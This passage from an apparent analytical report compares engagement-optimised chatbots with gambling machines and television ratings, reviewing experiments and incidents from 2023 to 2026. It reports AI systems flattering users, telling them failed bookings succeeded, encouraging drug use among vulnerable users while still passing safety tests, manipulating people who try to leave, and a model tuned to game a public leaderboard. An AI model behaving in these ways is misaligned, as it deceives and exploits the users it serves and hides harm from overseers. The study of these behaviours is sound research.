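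Disguised losses may also prolong play. Graydon and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which people played longer through a losing streak when it contained more disguised losses. They also cite a study of machine records by Leino and colleagues, in which players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one. However, a disguised loss returns some credit, which may explain part of the difference.

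False praise from an AI should last longer when quality is a matter of judgement than when the user can run a program and see it crash. A suspicious slot machine player can check the credit counter, but the writer of a weak short story has no similar check.

Another prediction is that these systems will give uneven rewards and make it easy to try again. Gambling machines paid out unpredictably and let the player try again at once, and many displayed near misses. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, concludes that near misses are more arousing, motivating and frustrating than ordinary losses. Ten of the 11 studies that measured sweating found a strong response, though this doesn't show that near misses keep people playing.

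Generative AI involves chance even if no designer adds it. The same request can produce a good picture once and a bad one the next time, and a portrait that is perfect except for one hand is a kind of near miss. Unlike a spin, the flawed portrait may also teach the user how to word the next request. Competition pushes companies to reduce this variation, since most customers would prefer a product that works the first time, so this is one of the less certain predictions. It should hold best where users pay for each attempt, because the company then earns money from a failed picture, as a casino does from a losing spin.

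Turns should also become fast and take little effort, as they did when buttons replaced handles. In several of the 11 studies of gambling speed that Harris and Griffiths reviewed, people preferred faster games or found them more exciting. The effects on behaviour were less consistent. Ten people in treatment for gambling problems played an average of 56 games when the result came after two seconds and 39 when it came after ten. In a Canadian laboratory, players made more bets when they could bet every five seconds instead of every 15, but did not spend significantly more time or money.

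Faster replies thus seem to increase the number of turns more reliably than the time spent, so the prediction is stronger for a company that counts messages than for one that counts minutes. But speed is weaker evidence of this kind of selection than ready-made replies that the user can send with one tap. Users like quick answers whatever the developer measures, while ready-made replies save them the effort of deciding what to say.

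### Keeping regular users

The best account of how casinos treated regular customers is *Lucky Numbers* (Binkley, 2000), a Wall Street Journal article about Harrah's, a chain of 21 casinos. Over two years the company had run thousands of trials to find out what made people gamble more. In one, customers in Jackson, Mississippi, who were offered $60 in chips gambled far more than a similar group offered a free room, two steak dinners and $30 in chips.

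Harrah's introduced gold, platinum and diamond cards, with rewards that grew with the amount a customer gambled. This discourages leaving, because a diamond customer has to start again elsewhere. A chatbot's memory of its user should have the same effect, and selection for return visits should favour such features. The casino evidence is mixed, though. Harrah's already had a loyalty card when an executive noted that its customers spent only 36 cents of every gambling dollar there. The company later dropped bonus points that cost $14 million a year, after finding that they motivated few people.

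Memory could give users a stronger reason to stay than points do, because it improves the answers. For the same reason, the presence of memory alone is weak evidence of a company's motives. Leaving is harder if users can't take their history with them.

AI built to hold attention will probably give special treatment to its heaviest users. Harrah's found that people who spent $100 to $499 a trip were about 30% of its gamblers but brought in 80% of its revenue and nearly all of its profit. They were regulars rather than the rich visitors casinos had traditionally courted with free flights.

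A developer can end up favouring heavy users without targeting them. Suppose 5% of users account for half of all minutes. A change that raises their use by 20% and cuts everyone else's by 10% raises total minutes by 5%, so it succeeds in a test that measures total minutes even though 95% of users now use the product less. A test that counts how many people return gives each person equal weight, so it should favour heavy users less.

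Companies will probably also message users who have stayed away. When a regular gambler skipped a monthly visit, Harrah's wrote or telephoned with an offer such as a free meal. In one trial, it sent offers that expired in consecutive two-week periods to monthly visitors who lived nearby and pressed the slot buttons quickly. Their visits rose from 1.1 to 1.4 a month. These figures come from Harrah's, which was proud of its results, and Binkley gives none for a comparison group.

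Television networks had to use the same appeal to win back all their viewers. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that cliffhangers and their resolutions temporarily returned *Dallas* to the top ten after its ratings began to slip. A chatbot company can write to each absent user separately, at almost no cost, and mention their last conversation.

### One product for each person

The last prediction is that generative AI will move away from the least objectionable programme. Networks made bland programmes because everybody had to watch the same thing. Casinos could treat customers differently. Schüll reports in *The Touch-point Collective* that Harrah's divided its customers into 90 groups and marketed to each differently. At another casino, a map of player data showed women under 30 leaving a popular row of machines at the same time every evening. They left because men coming out of a nearby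 show were pestering them. The casino gave the women a separate area with the machines they liked, and its profits soon passed their previous level.

The reasoning behind the guess in The New York Review of Books that thirty-six channels would leave room for ballet applies more strongly to chatbots, which can in effect give each user a separate channel. Selection for use should therefore adapt a chatbot's tone, and perhaps its opinions, to each user. Material that would annoy most people is no longer a risk if the developer can show it only to those who enjoy it.

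### Observations that would count against the predictions

A fair test of the comparison with slot machines and broadcast ratings requires a product that its developer trains or selects for how much people use it. If a company judges its accounting software by whether the accounts balance, a lack of flattery in that software isn't evidence for or against the comparison.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
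|---|---|
| No natural stopping point | Versions that simply stop when the task is done win tests on use |
| Hooks when the user tries to leave | A goodbye gets only a goodbye, or hooks reduce return visits and developers drop them |
| Praise for poor work | Selection for use leaves the chatbot's verdicts on weak work as critical as before |
| Uneven rewards with a cheap retry | A consistent version gets more use than an uneven one of the same average quality |
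| Fast, low-effort turns | Slower replies, or no ready-made ones to tap, leave the number of messages unchanged |
| Memory and loyalty features that make leaving costly | Developers make it easy to move a full history to a rival, without legal pressure |
| Special attention to the heaviest users | Developers make no extra effort to keep them, even where they bring in most of the revenue |
| Messages that call back absent users | Developers write only to people who asked for reminders, or randomised trials find no effect on return |
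| Tailoring to individuals | After months of use, people with opposite tastes still get the same tone and opinions |

### When the comparison should fail

A chatbot provider that charges a flat subscription has less reason to prolong use than a casino, which earns money from each extra spin, or a broadcast network, which can serve an extra viewer at no cost. Each extra reply uses computing power and brings in no revenue. If a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the provider one cent, a subscriber who gets 500 replies leaves the provider $15 after that cost, while one who gets 3,000 loses it $10. The most profitable subscriber renews every month but rarely uses the chatbot. The provider therefore has reason to limit its heaviest users and keep answers short, though loyalty features and messages to absent users still make sense because they may prevent cancellations. It may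 still end up encouraging daily use if staff track daily return as a quick substitute for renewal and choose changes that increase it.

Tasks with a clear end also leave less room for engagement optimisation. Someone filling in a tax form wants to finish and will notice if a chatbot makes the job longer, though they may not if they have no quicker chatbot to compare it with. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, maximising use comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Practical work often meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because a slow chatbot's replies can each be worth much less than a quick one's.

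When the buyer is not the user, the outcome depends on what the buyer wants. An employer who pays for a chatbot wants finished work and has no reason to pay for an employee's hour of pleasant conversation. Television's buyers were not its users either, but they were advertisers paying for viewers' time. *Counting Heads* (Levine, 1978) describes television's business as delivering "a market to an advertiser".

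Advertising should therefore strengthen most of the predictions. Levine gives a price of about $4 per thousand advertisements, or 0.4 cents each. A chatbot company that earned this much from an advertisement beside each reply would still lose money if replies cost one cent. But if a reply cost 0.2 cents, each additional one would add 0.2 cents of profit, whereas under a flat subscription it would reduce profit by 0.2 cents. Such a change should make the predictions about stopping points, hooks, speed and heavy users more likely to come true. If the predicted features appeared soon after a product adopted advertising, that would be good evidence for the comparison.

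Advertisers also care whose time they are buying. Levine reports that by the 1970s they placed little value on viewers over 49, so a chatbot funded by advertising will probably be designed most of all to keep the users advertisers want most. It might tailor its answers to users slightly less, because advertisers may not want their products next to opinions that offend other customers. If advertisers pay only for clicks, a useful answer can even reduce revenue, as in the Bing experiment, where worse search results raised advertising revenue.

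### The hindsight problem

These predictions date from December 2026, when some of the results were already public. ChatGPT's flattery had been in the news for more than a year and a half, so predicting praise for poor work required no foresight. The comparison with gambling was not new either. In April, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the lawyer bringing a case in California had accused Meta and Google of designing their apps to work like "digital casinos", and that Schüll thought the comparison apt.

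Hindsight also affects which older features are listed. A list written in 2020 might have included huge jackpots, sudden cuts and zooms, or special attractions timed for ratings periods. Omitting features with no obvious counterpart in chatbots makes the older industries look like better guides than they are.

Some of the predictions would be weak evidence even without this problem. Speed, memory and tailoring make a product better for people who use it sensibly, so developers would probably have added them anyway. Suppose fast replies were 95% likely if the comparison is sound and 90% likely if it is not. Seeing them would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 51%. If praise for poor work were 70% likely in the first case and 20% in the second, seeing it would raise the probability from 50% to 78%. But that calculation depends on estimating how likely the praise was before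 anyone had seen it, and people who already know what happened tend to skew such estimates to suit their argument. Experiments that train the same model with and without a reward for use avoid much of this difficulty, because the version without the reward shows what would have happened anyway.

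## Language models trained on user and audience signals, 2023 to 2025

Companies and university researchers ran several experiments of this kind between 2023 and 2025. In some, the reward depended on whether real users replied, clicked on a heart or came back. In others, it came from simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person and react to what they read. Simulated users let researchers study harms that they could not ethically risk with people, but the results apply to real users only if they react as the simulated ones do.

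### Chai's reward for replies

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a reward model on real users' conversations. Paying people to judge which responses are engaging is slow and expensive, so the researchers took labels from what users had already done. The simplest label was 1 if the user sent another message after a response and 0 if not.

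In a short chat with someone who has had a bad day at work, that rule might work out as follows.

| What the chatbot does | What the user does next | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the day | Describes it | 1 |
| Makes a joke about it | Writes back angrily | 1 |
| Apologises and sympathises | Writes back, delighted | 1 |
| Suggests calling a friend | Closes the app and calls one | 0 |

The angry reply produces the same label as the delighted one, and the only response labeled zero may have given the best advice. A stricter rule requiring two more messages would also label the third response zero, because the user sent only one message after it.

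A single label means little, but the reward model learned from up to 24 million labelled responses. The chatbot itself stayed the same. For each user message, it produced four responses, the reward model estimated how likely each was to get a reply, and the app showed the one with the highest estimate.

A small increase in the chance that a user replies can make conversations much longer. If each response has a 90% chance of getting a reply, a conversation contains 10 responses on average. At 93.3%, it contains about 15.

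Chai also has a button that replaces a response the user dislikes, which gave the researchers a second label. In a 30-day A/B test, they compared the chatbot without a reward model to versions of it with reward models that predicted different things.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
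| Not ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in retention are relative and have margins of error of about 4.5 points. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13%. Irvine and colleagues also report that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in their detailed results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a better chatbot.

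The label that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. This result fits the argument that return visits are better evidence of satisfaction than time spent, since people apparently returned more often when the app showed them fewer responses they disliked. But Chai measured use and ratings, not whether its users were better off.

Adding a one-second delay to responses shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%, which supports the prediction that selection for use favours fast turns. The researchers also trained reward models on star ratings. A model that predicted whether a response would get at least two of four stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, an increase too small to rule out chance. Avoiding bad responses seemed to matter more than finding excellent ones, much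 as Paul Klein said of television. But users already gave four stars to 84% of the responses they rated, so the top rating may have carried little information.

### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

Chai's experiment shows how use changed, but gives little evidence of how the chatbot's behaviour changed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined behaviour directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played users and rated its responses, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the ratings.

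They built four settings in which users might approve of bad behaviour. In the first, users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved when they got it. In the second, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users disliked hearing about the error but could not see it themselves. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the conversation higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

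Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family changed in similar ways.

Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others sound advice. If 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement, a model gets 98 approvals by giving everyone sound advice, 2 by encouraging everyone, and 100 by telling the two groups apart. Training therefore rewards the model for finding the vulnerable users, however few they are, while a developer who watches the average sees only a slight improvement.

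The model could tell the groups apart because the researchers had put hints in the vulnerable users' backgrounds, for example that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Other differences between the groups also let the model distinguish them. This is an unpleasant form of the predicted adaptation to individuals, and a product that remembers its users would have plenty of hints.

Standard safety tests did not reveal the harmful behaviour. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer could have mistaken it for a solution.

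The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model then discouraged people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The main weakness is that the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues call the third setting unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people give feedback like this. Such a minority seems likely to exist. It is less clear that their feedback would affect training, because real users rarely rate anything, and a reward model trained on sparse, noisy ratings might miss a group as small as 2%.

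### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update produced a milder form of the same problem with real users. The update included a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory, and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company blamed, in particular, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

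OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for the model discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because the results were good and the only evidence against it was its testers' doubts. OpenAI later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT responded that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

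People liked the update in testing but disliked it after its public release, which is puzzling. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not be typical. Praise also loses its value when people can see that everyone else is getting it, and people in a small test had little chance to compare responses.

Restoring the previous version did not get rid of the flattery. That version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. ChatGPT also has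 hundreds of millions of users, and some would have had a crisis whatever it wrote.

The episode is weaker evidence about training on approval than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no figures for its A/B tests. But it answers the main doubt about the simulations, since nobody had instructed these users to reward flattery.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when A/B tests looked good. That last promise addresses the decision that went wrong, but the company would have to keep it just when good metrics gave it a reason to launch.

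In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users said they felt they had lost a friend. By October, Nick Turley was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Their loyalty may show that GPT-4o served them well, or that they were the people most susceptible to its flattery.

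### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta isolated the effect of an approval signal more cleanly, again with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can attach to a response from the Meta AI chatbot. About one response in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model using this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight given to the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

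| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses, but it is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% range of about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent but the same person may have sent many. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert ratings, so the fall does not show directly that users got less help.

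The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model with the high weight also used phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when nobody was leaving, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions rewarded for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that was not.

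Han and colleagues found the reason in the training data. People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. In the chat about the bad day at work, the suggestion to call a friend scored zero under Chai's rule because the user then left, but it might well have got a heart under Meta's.

Rewarding hearts favoured warm goodbyes, whereas a reward for replies favours whatever keeps a conversation going. The prediction that chatbots will lose their natural stopping points therefore applies to rewards for continued use, not to every reward from users. A developer who chose hearts to increase use could end up with shorter conversations.

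Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of responses with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But 10 points is 100 times the average rate of hearts. If the relationship were causal and held for small changes, an increase from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds by about 0.02%. The correlation therefore gives little reason to think the extra hearts improved retention.

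Meta's main remedy was to put less weight on hearts. The version with a moderate weight still said "bye" more often than the baseline but did not repeat it absurdly. Han and colleagues suggest a better remedy for future work, counting predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. Their experiment added the two scores, so a response could make up for being less useful by being charming. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent that, provided the helpfulness model gave pointless goodbyes low scores.

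### Competing for a simulated audience

Chatbots also write for people other than their users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

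The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another language model checked for false or misleading claims.

| | Gain in win rate | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
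| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasise the relative increases. The largest, 189% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, amounts to about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred. Some of the errors were small, such as giving a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Their summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

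The researchers repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive and produced more misleading sales pitches and more populist campaign statements. But disinformation in the campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts fell slightly. If the results depend this much on how researchers describe a simulated audience, they are a poor guide to how often training on a real one would produce falsehoods.

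In one part of the study, real people compared pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), which is close to the gain in the simulation. This shows that persuasiveness carried over from simulated readers to real ones, but not that the false claims persuaded them, and few of Llama's sales pitches contained any. Real customers can also return a product that does not match its description, which the simulated customers could not do.

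### Leaderboards as ratings

Developers compete for visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores influence judgements about billions of dollars of investment.

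The leaderboard estimates each model's strength from the opponents it beats. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 51.4% for a 10-point lead.

Leaderboard scores have some of the commercial role of television ratings, but they measure which of two answers voters preferred, not whether people kept using the model. This makes the leaderboard closer to the BBC's Appreciation Index, although the leaderboard's scores are public and developers have a strong reason to compete for them.

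In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 model that reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised its entry to appeal to voters. Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older competitors when the operators tested it.

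Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one entry. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. To show how this might help, they entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

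The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error on the two copies overlapped. That is true, but a developer who can discard the lower-scoring copy benefits from this error. With margins of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Arena's stronger reply is that the advantage fades as people cast new votes after the release. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough for a model to win 51.6% of votes against an equal opponent.

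Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, based on a simulation. Arena objected that these depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. Their paper also reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena's argument seems stronger on this point. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

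The two sides also disputed who benefits from the votes and prompts that visitors provide. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% leaderboard data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% without such data, but improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges that test, so the result may not apply to human voters. Still, the lack of improvement elsewhere suggests that the model had learned how to score well on this kind of test rather than improved generally. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models that fit the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

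Most of this dispute, like the 1963 American hearings on television ratings, is about accuracy. Arena says private testing helps developers find their best models, which is good for everyone. That is right if "best" means the model voters prefer. More votes would measure that preference more precisely, but they could not show whether people liked the emoji-filled Llama 4 because its answers were better.

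## Retention features in chatbots and companion apps, 2025 and 2026

The predictions should be most accurate for companion apps, because these apps sell conversation and most of them earn more from people who keep talking. General assistants such as ChatGPT are a harder test, since many people open them to finish a task. The best-tested prediction is that a product will try to keep people using it when they are about to leave.

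### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. A goodbye signals that the user has decided to leave while the app can still respond.

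The researchers then audited six popular apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether the replies to the farewell were manipulative, reviewing 200 from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
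| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Across all 1,200 farewells, 31% drew a manipulative reply. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed for an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the character held the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm.

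Three experiments then tested these replies on 3,458 American adults (the paper's summary gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each got one of six replies at random, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the third, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

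| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more use after the goodbye. On the table's averages, people who got the hint sent nearly 16 times as many messages as people who got a neutral reply, but stayed only six times as long. Both ratios are large partly because the neutral group did almost nothing after the reply. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds, and some of that comes from its wording, since people have to write back to hear the "one more thing".

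People who sent extra messages were not necessarily enjoying themselves. Of 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, they repeated that they were leaving in 75% and gave a polite excuse in 43%. Even a message like "You can't stop me" counts as use, just as a second search did when Bing's results were broken. Anger was associated with more messages but not with more time. Curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect, while enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers randomised only the replies and asked about feelings afterwards. But the second experiment, with 1,160 people, found the same pattern. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

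Intention to quit rose for three of the five tactics, but not for the hint, which prolonged use the most. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That seems a little too strong, because participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it didn't bother them enough to make them want to leave. De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the summary of a later talk on this research, adds that curiosity influences people less when they sense a manipulative motive.

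A company that chose replies to goodbyes by how much they prolonged use should therefore end up with mostly hints, and if it also tracked cancellations, it should drop the pleading. The audited apps fit neither pattern. Only 16% of their manipulative replies were hints, while 21% implied that the chatbot would suffer, although such replies prolonged use least and put people off badly. Chai, which in 2023 had trained a chatbot to get replies from users, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that sold upgrades.

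The hooks exist and they work, although none of the experiments measured whether people came back the next day. Selection for use probably did not produce all the hooks. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked from popular characters, and a clingy character may be popular because people enjoy the drama. Language models are also trained on a great deal of romantic fiction, which may make them clingy. Repeating the audit every year would help test for selection, which should make hints more common and pleading rarer.

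### Closing questions

A chatbot can use a question to prolong a conversation at any point, not only when the user says goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. Participants described follow-up questions at the end of every turn. One man told his companion that talking had made him feel better, which would have been a natural place to stop. The companion asked him to describe the feeling in more detail and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. When another man was leaving for school, his companion asked him to report back that night. Like a cliffhanger, this request lets the session end but gives the user a reason to return.

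The first man was using Grok and the second ChatGPT, so closing questions also appear outside companion apps. But both men had set up a romantic relationship, in which questions about one's day are normal. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about such relationships, and they do not report how often questions appeared. A closing question can also be useful, as when a chatbot needs a patient's age to explain a test result. In Meta's experiment, models trained to receive hearts asked fewer follow-up questions, which showed that the frequency of these questions depends on what training rewards.

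### Varying answers and slot payouts

People often claim that chatbot answers work like slot machine payouts, because the same request can bring a brilliant reply or a dull one and a button lets the user try again. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists varying replies among the features that earlier design research had named as possibly addictive.

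The comparison with slot machines is an argument from resemblance, and none of the experiments described here tests it. Chai's comes closest, because users came back more often when the company used a reward model to avoid responses they would replace, whereas in the slot machine theory, losing spins are part of what keeps people playing. But the reward model presumably also raised the average quality of the responses, so the result does not settle whether the theory applies to chatbots.

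Shen and colleagues draw their main explanation from users' own accounts. They call it the "AI Genie", meaning that users get exactly what they want with very little effort. This explanation also points away from slot machines, because a chatbot that always gives users what they want is close to the opposite of a machine that pays on one spin in seven.

A proper test would keep average quality the same. Suppose one chatbot always gives answers worth 3 out of 5, and another gives answers worth 1 or 5 with equal probability. People might well send more requests to the second, but that alone would not show a slot machine effect, because trying again is sensible when retries are free. They would get a 5 after two attempts on average, and they would never get one from the steady chatbot. The pigeon experiments suggest a better measure, which is how long people in each group keep asking after researchers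 stop the good answers without warning.

Some companion apps include slot machine features directly. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. One of them, Linky, had slot machine mini-games and let users spend its in-app currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others. These features were added deliberately, so they show that an AI company has copied gambling, but they don't show that selecting AI for how much people use it reinvents gambling.

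The list of possibly addictive features also includes the immediate display of responses. Most chatbots show text as the model produces it, so the user can start reading before the answer is complete. In Chai's experiment, delays shortened conversations, which gives some support for including this feature. But people dislike waiting, so a company that cared only about usefulness would display text the same way.

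### Levels, memory and messages to absent users

Rauh and colleagues recorded each app as a new user would see it, before and after paying. A dash in the table means they did not report the feature.

| | Replika | Linky | Paradot | HiWaifu | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels that track the relationship | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Reward for opening the app each day | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
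| Reward for turning on notifications | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Random card draws | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Nudges to return regularly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The levels resemble Harrah's gold and diamond cards. Certain actions raise the user's level with a character, which unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". Someone who moves to another app starts again at the lowest level. In 2025, Character.AI's account deletion screen warned users that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared".

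Memory also makes an app harder to leave, and companies can charge for it. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would bring up small details she had mentioned days earlier, which made her feel that it cared. Paradot displayed a notice that it was creating memories, then asked the user to pay to see them. General assistants are harder to leave for a more practical reason. *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article on failed AI apps from 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service, notes that switching becomes much harder once people have connected an assistant to their email, calendar and work software.

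All five apps nudged users to return, for example with notifications or expressions of worry after an absence. Linky sent many unrequested messages and did not make clear which came from people and which from AI characters. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent her notifications, including one asking why she was with someone else. Neither study measured whether the messages brought anyone back.

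Some of the audit's findings fit the comparison poorly. Nomi had no levels, games or shop. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, which a company trying only to increase use would not do. Many of the manipulative designs that Rauh and colleagues recorded were meant to sell subscriptions or hide prices. These companies seem to be after money by any route, including longer conversations.

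### Romance in long conversations

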